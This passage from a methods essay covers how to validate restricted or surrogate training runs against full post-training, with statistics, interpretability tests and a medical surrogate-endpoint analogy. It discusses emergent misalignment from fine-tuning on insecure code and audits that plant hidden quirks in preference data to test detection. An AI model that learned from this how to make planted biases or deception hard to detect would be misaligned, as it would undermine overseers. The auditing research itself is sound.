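| DPO, 60 steps | 161–187 | 149–167 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 172–197 | 180–201 | 0 of 5 |

A run's difference from the base model exceeds the noise if it is larger than the difference between any two runs of the same recipe. Supervised fine-tuning clearly passed this test, and passed again on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of autoencoders. Even so, two supervised runs differed from each other by more than half as much as either differed from the base, so anyone who compared only one trained model with the base would attribute to the recipe many changes that a second run wouldn't repeat.

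The GRPO runs were no further from the base model than from each other. But GRPO had certainly changed the model, because accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling tasks rose by 36 percentage points. Chen and colleagues therefore call the result a non-detection, not evidence that GRPO left no trace. The texts had little to do with calling functions, and the GRPO runs also differed in length and, in one case, in reward, which may have increased the noise. A change common to all five runs could also be too small for this method to detect. Likewise, a company that finds no difference between its surrogate and the full run has to show that its measure can detect differences that matter before relying on that result.

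The number of runs limits how much such a comparison can establish. Suppose training changed the model no more than a new seed would. If the base model then behaves like one more run, each of the *k* + 1 models is equally likely to be the odd one out, and the chance that all *k* runs fall outside the noise is at most

p = 1 / (k + 1)

With four runs, this chance is 1 in 5, however large the gap. Lowering it to 5% takes at least 19 runs, and Chen and colleagues later trained 20 supervised ones, all of which fell outside. Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. When all four runs of one recipe changed more than all four of the other, as happened with supervised fine-tuning and DPO at 29 steps, the corresponding chance is 1 in 35. Four surrogate runs and four full runs could likewise show that a surrogate differs from its target, but overlapping results would not show that the two are equivalent.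 To show equivalence, the company would have to decide beforehand how large a difference it could tolerate and then show that the real difference is smaller.

Chen and colleagues caught two mistakes that are easy to repeat. In their first analysis of DPO, the number of runs outside the noise rose from none to two to four as training got longer, but this apparent trend disappeared when they rebuilt all the graphs on one type of graphics processor. They also found that the top 1% of features received 42.9% of the link weight after GRPO. Someone who hadn't checked the base model, where the figure was 42.7%, might have taken this for an effect of RL.

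The supervised fine-tuning and DPO runs both used LoRA, so these results do not give the noise floor of full supervised fine-tuning or full DPO. The supervised run used only 900 function-calling examples, so part of the clear signal may be the constant shift that narrow training tends to produce.

### Seven tests

The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. In each, the company should compare the gap between the surrogate and the target with the gap between two full runs.

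| Test | If the surrogate passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do side effects match as well as gains? | It probably changes a similar range of behaviour | It met the objective differently, or went much further |
| Do the models agree case by case, including on unfamiliar inputs? | They probably learned similar rules | Similar scores hide different solutions |
| Do they respond alike to changed data or rewards? | It can help forecast changes of that kind | Its results may apply only to restricted training |
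| Does the same intervention have the same effect in both? | They share the step that the intervention tested | They differ at that step, or the intervention does not carry over |
| Do rival surrogates agree? | The conclusion does not depend on one design | The design may have produced the conclusion |
| Can it recover a bias planted in full training? | It can detect that kind of bias | Finding no bias with it means little |
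| Do predictions fixed in advance come true? | Nobody fitted the explanation to the results | The explanation needs revising before anyone relies on it |

Comparing side effects is an informative test because training does not optimize for them. Any run that optimizes the objective well will match the full run's gain, but two runs that work differently will often differ in behavior the objective doesn't measure. The labelled adapter failed this test when it wrote unreadable answers, and low-rank LoRA failed it on insecure code, where it produced broader misalignment than full fine-tuning.

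For agreement on individual cases, the base model and a second full run provide natural reference points. If A(X, T) is the share of prompts on which model X agrees with the full run T, a company could calculate

[A(S, T) − A(B, T)] / [A(T′, T) − A(B, T)]

where S is the surrogate, B the base model and T′ a second full run. If the base model agrees with the full run on 70% of prompts, the second full run on 90% and the surrogate on 85%, the result is 15/20, or 75%. The test set should include prompts for which rival explanations predict different answers, such as ones where a long answer would normally have no headings.

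A surrogate may accurately reproduce the effect of one change in the data but not another. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, LoRA approximated the misalignment from full fine-tuning fairly well when the training data was bad medical advice, but not when it was insecure code. A company that had tested LoRA only on medical advice would have trusted it too much.

### Testing the mechanism

A surrogate can pass all three of these behavioural tests and still differ internally from the fully trained model. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem and propose interchange interventions as one way to address it. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an internal value from the first run into the second, and records how the second answer changes. For the company's formatting features, the first prompt might ask for a comparison of three phones and the second for a note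 of condolence. If copying the features' values makes both the surrogate and the fully trained model put headings in the note, the two models probably share that step of the computation. Meral and colleagues ran a similar test when they swapped text keys and values between models.

The result of such a test can depend on when the intervention is made. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, removing the misalignment direction from a finished model cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But steering away from such a direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment. Steering with random directions caused no such rise, so the effect depended on the particular direction. A company therefore has to intervene at the same stage in the surrogate and the target, and use random controls in both.

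A change in internal structure doesn't establish a changed mechanism either. When Chen and colleagues disrupted the features that had become prominent after supervised fine-tuning, the model's output changed 12 times as much, on average, as when they disrupted matched random features. If these features were part of a new mechanism, training should have increased their effect relative to that of features prominent only in the base model. Their relative effect fell in two of three versions of the test, and the third version failed a validity check. The researchers concluded that training had changed which features were active together, but did not claim that it had created a new mechanism.

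Barez and colleagues suggest two further approaches. Researchers could train surrogates to respond to interchange interventions as the target does. That seems promising, but they would have to keep some interventions back for testing, since a surrogate could otherwise learn to match the target only on the interventions used in training. Theorists might also derive an upper limit on how much a surrogate's internal computation can differ from the target's, given how accurately it reproduces the target's activations. The derivation would need further assumptions about the models or the inputs, because accuracy alone can't provide a useful limit. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers of its toy network perfectly on every training input and still left out a step.

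Rival surrogates could differ in the layer they change, their rank, their autoencoder or their random seed. If nearly all of them strengthen formatting features, the conclusion is less likely to be an accident of one design. The surrogates may still share a limitation, for instance if none can change attention. Even careful analysis of the target can leave rival explanations. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2023 explained the algorithm that small networks use for certain algebraic operations. A 2024 paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete.

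### Finding a bias that someone planted

Companies would often like to use a surrogate to rule something out, for example to show that training did not teach the model to deceive. Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism missing from the surrogate may still exist in the target. They recommend that researchers report how much they searched, for example "no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest scores". A company can also find out how often its method misses a bias by planting a known one in full training and giving the surrogate to investigators who don't know what it is. The investigators should study unaltered training in the same way, to show how often they find a bias that isn't there.

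How the company plants the bias makes a large difference. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. For the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into some of the preference pairs for OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and then repeated its DPO stage.

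They then tried to identify the quirks with four interpretability methods. One was an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Investigators using it identified the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk came from the realistic method. Mixing unrelated data into the simpler methods did not reliably make quirks harder to find. The way the researchers generated the training data affected the results, but the order of the data hardly mattered for the one quirk on which they tested it.

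Finding a bias added by a short extra round of training is an easier test for a surrogate than finding one learned during full post-training. The company should therefore put several kinds of bias into the preference data of the full run. Szablewski and colleagues studied methods for reading finished models, so the success rates they report do not apply to restricted training runs, which might do better or worse. The quirks they studied were also simpler than deception.

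Researchers should write down their predictions, and what would count as a failure, before the full run finishes. Drake and Eberstadt found that the weight changes from LoRA training on insecure code were concentrated along their misalignment direction at 3.7 times the level expected by chance. They then predicted the same for a direction built from independent data, but there the concentration was at most 1.5 times chance. That failed prediction narrowed what they could claim about the mechanism.

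### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for longer. Clinical trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, something quick such as cholesterol, in place of an outcome that takes years, such as a heart attack. The theory of surrogate endpoints can be applied to training by analogy. Prompts take the place of patients, a change to the training data takes the place of a treatment, and the restricted run's result is the surrogate for the full run's.

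The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) revealed the best-known failure of a surrogate. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack were associated with sudden death, so doctors treated suppressing them as a surrogate for preventing death and expected drugs that did so to save lives. According to a review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial assigned 755 patients to one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to placebo. The drugs had reduced extra beats in all of these patients before assignment. Researchers stopped this part of the trial after an average of 10 months because patients taking the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those taking placebo.

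A closer association between surrogate and outcome would not have prevented this kind of error. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a surrogate can be perfectly correlated with the outcome within each group of a trial and still predict the wrong direction for the treatment's effect. Suppose a patient's risk is twice the surrogate's value without treatment and four times its value with treatment. If treatment lowers the average surrogate value from 10 to 8, average risk rises from 20 to 32. The paper gives the example of combined hormone replacement therapy, which lowers cholesterol but raises the rate of cardiac events.

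In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that rules this out. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome. For training, this would mean that once a company knows the restricted run's result, knowing which data set produced it should not help predict the full run's result. In the LoRA experiments it would help, since the data set determined whether LoRA was a good guide to misalignment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that no finite set of data can show that the treatment makes exactly no difference to the prediction once the surrogate result is known.

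Later methods measure the association at two levels, as Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain. At the level of patients, researchers ask how well one person's surrogate result predicts that person's outcome. At the level of trials, they ask whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. If αᵢ is the effect on the surrogate in trial *i* and βᵢ the effect on the outcome, the trial-level measure in its simplest form is

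R²(trial) = corr(αᵢ, βᵢ)²

Weir and Taylor quote British guidance that an association between patients is not enough to validate a surrogate. For the same reason, prompt-by-prompt agreement cannot show that a restricted run will respond to new data as full training does. The linear datamodeling score closely resembles the trial-level measure because it compares predicted and actual results across many changes to the data.

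The analogy with surrogate endpoints in medicine is imperfect because a restricted run and a full run produce separate models, and neither causes the other. A surrogate endpoint and the final outcome occur in the same patient, and the first may be a step toward the second. But a company can train the same starting model many times, while doctors cannot give one patient both treatments under identical conditions.

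### A worked example

Here is how a company might test whether its restricted run predicts the effect of preference data on formatting. All the numbers are invented. It prepares its usual data and six variants, carries out three full runs on each, and trains one surrogate on each. It then measures the percentage of answers with headings or lists. With the usual data, the figure is 60% after full training and 50% in the surrogate. The table shows the change from those figures in percentage points:

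| Change to the preference data | Effect in surrogate | Effect in full training |
|---|---|---|
| Remove pairs where only the preferred answer has headings | −6 | −12 |
| Reverse the preference in those pairs | −15 | −18 |
| Rewrite every answer as plain text | −19 | −26 |
| Remove pairs about honesty | +2 | −1 |
| Add pairs that favour short answers | +5 | −9 |
| Remove a random fifth of the pairs | −3 | 0 |

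The correlation between the two columns is 0.83, so the trial-level R² is 0.70. For short answers, the surrogate predicted more formatting, but full training produced less. Without the short-answer row, R² is 0.91. Dropping the row to raise R² would be cheating, but the company could investigate why it differs and test a new group of variants that change answer length.

Next, the company has to consider noise. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points for full runs. The standard error of a full-training effect, with three runs on the changed data and three on the usual data, is

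3 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 2.4

The effects of −1 and 0 are therefore compatible with no change. For the surrogates, the company repeats a few runs and finds a standard deviation of 2 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8. On short answers, the two effects are 14 points apart, and the standard error of that gap is √(2.4² + 2.8²), or about 3.7. The gap is nearly four times its standard error, so noise is unlikely to explain it.

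Checking agreement on individual prompts would not have revealed the problem. For every data set, including the one with short answers, the surrogate and the full model could agree on whether to use formatting for 85% of prompts. A company that checked only this agreement might conclude that the surrogate was equally reliable for all seven data sets.

Six variants are also too few to estimate the correlation well. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.83 is 0.07 to 0.98 with six variants, and would be 0.62 to 0.93 with 20. So if seed noise is small compared with the effects, the company would do better to use more variants and fewer seeds for each.

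Weir and Taylor also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that allows a confident prediction of some effect on the outcome. A straight line fitted to the six variants gives a threshold of about −17 points. Only the plain-text variant reached it, so the surrogate could predict the direction of only very large effects, despite its high correlation. Before relying on the surrogate, the company should use it to predict the result for a new variant, record the prediction, and then do the full run.

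### Why not just use full runs?

Companies use surrogates because full runs cost too much, yet validating the surrogate in the worked example takes 21 full runs. Validation is worthwhile when a company has many similar questions. If it has only one, it should train the full model with and without the change it is asking about. The 21 runs also answer the questions about the six variants directly, so the company needs the surrogate only for later questions.

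A company could also validate the surrogate on a smaller model, where full runs are affordable, and then check a few predictions at full size. The full-size check is necessary because results can change with scale. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, SimPO was the worst of five methods on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it improved the model by 10.0 points, compared with 8.0 for DPO and 0.6 for supervised fine-tuning.

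Medical regulators face a similar problem, since waiting for final outcomes delays useful drugs. Weir and Taylor recommend using conditional approval more often, in which regulators approve a drug on surrogate evidence and reassess it when trials of final outcomes finish. A company could likewise act on a surrogate's prediction when a mistake would be easy to reverse, and regularly check a random sample of predictions with full runs. If it checked only the surprising predictions, it would not learn how often the unsurprising ones were wrong.

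A surrogate validated on some runs is safest to use on others that change the same sort of thing within the range already tested. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* warns against using a surrogate validated for one class of drugs to judge another. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent cardiac events, but cholesterol was not a reliable guide to hormone therapy, which presumably does harm by another route. Fixed vectors reproduced RL-tuned image generators well, but Meral and colleagues found that they fell short when supervised training taught a generator new subjects. A new base model, objective, source of preferences or outcome is therefore a reason to validate again. In the example, the company's tests of predictions about formatting would not justify using the surrogate to predict honesty.

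We should also be careful about generalizing from a surrogate's failures. The flecainide review argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result from patients who had recently had a heart attack to people with different heart conditions. Similarly, LoRA's failure to predict full fine-tuning on insecure code is weak evidence about whether it would also fail on ordinary preference data.
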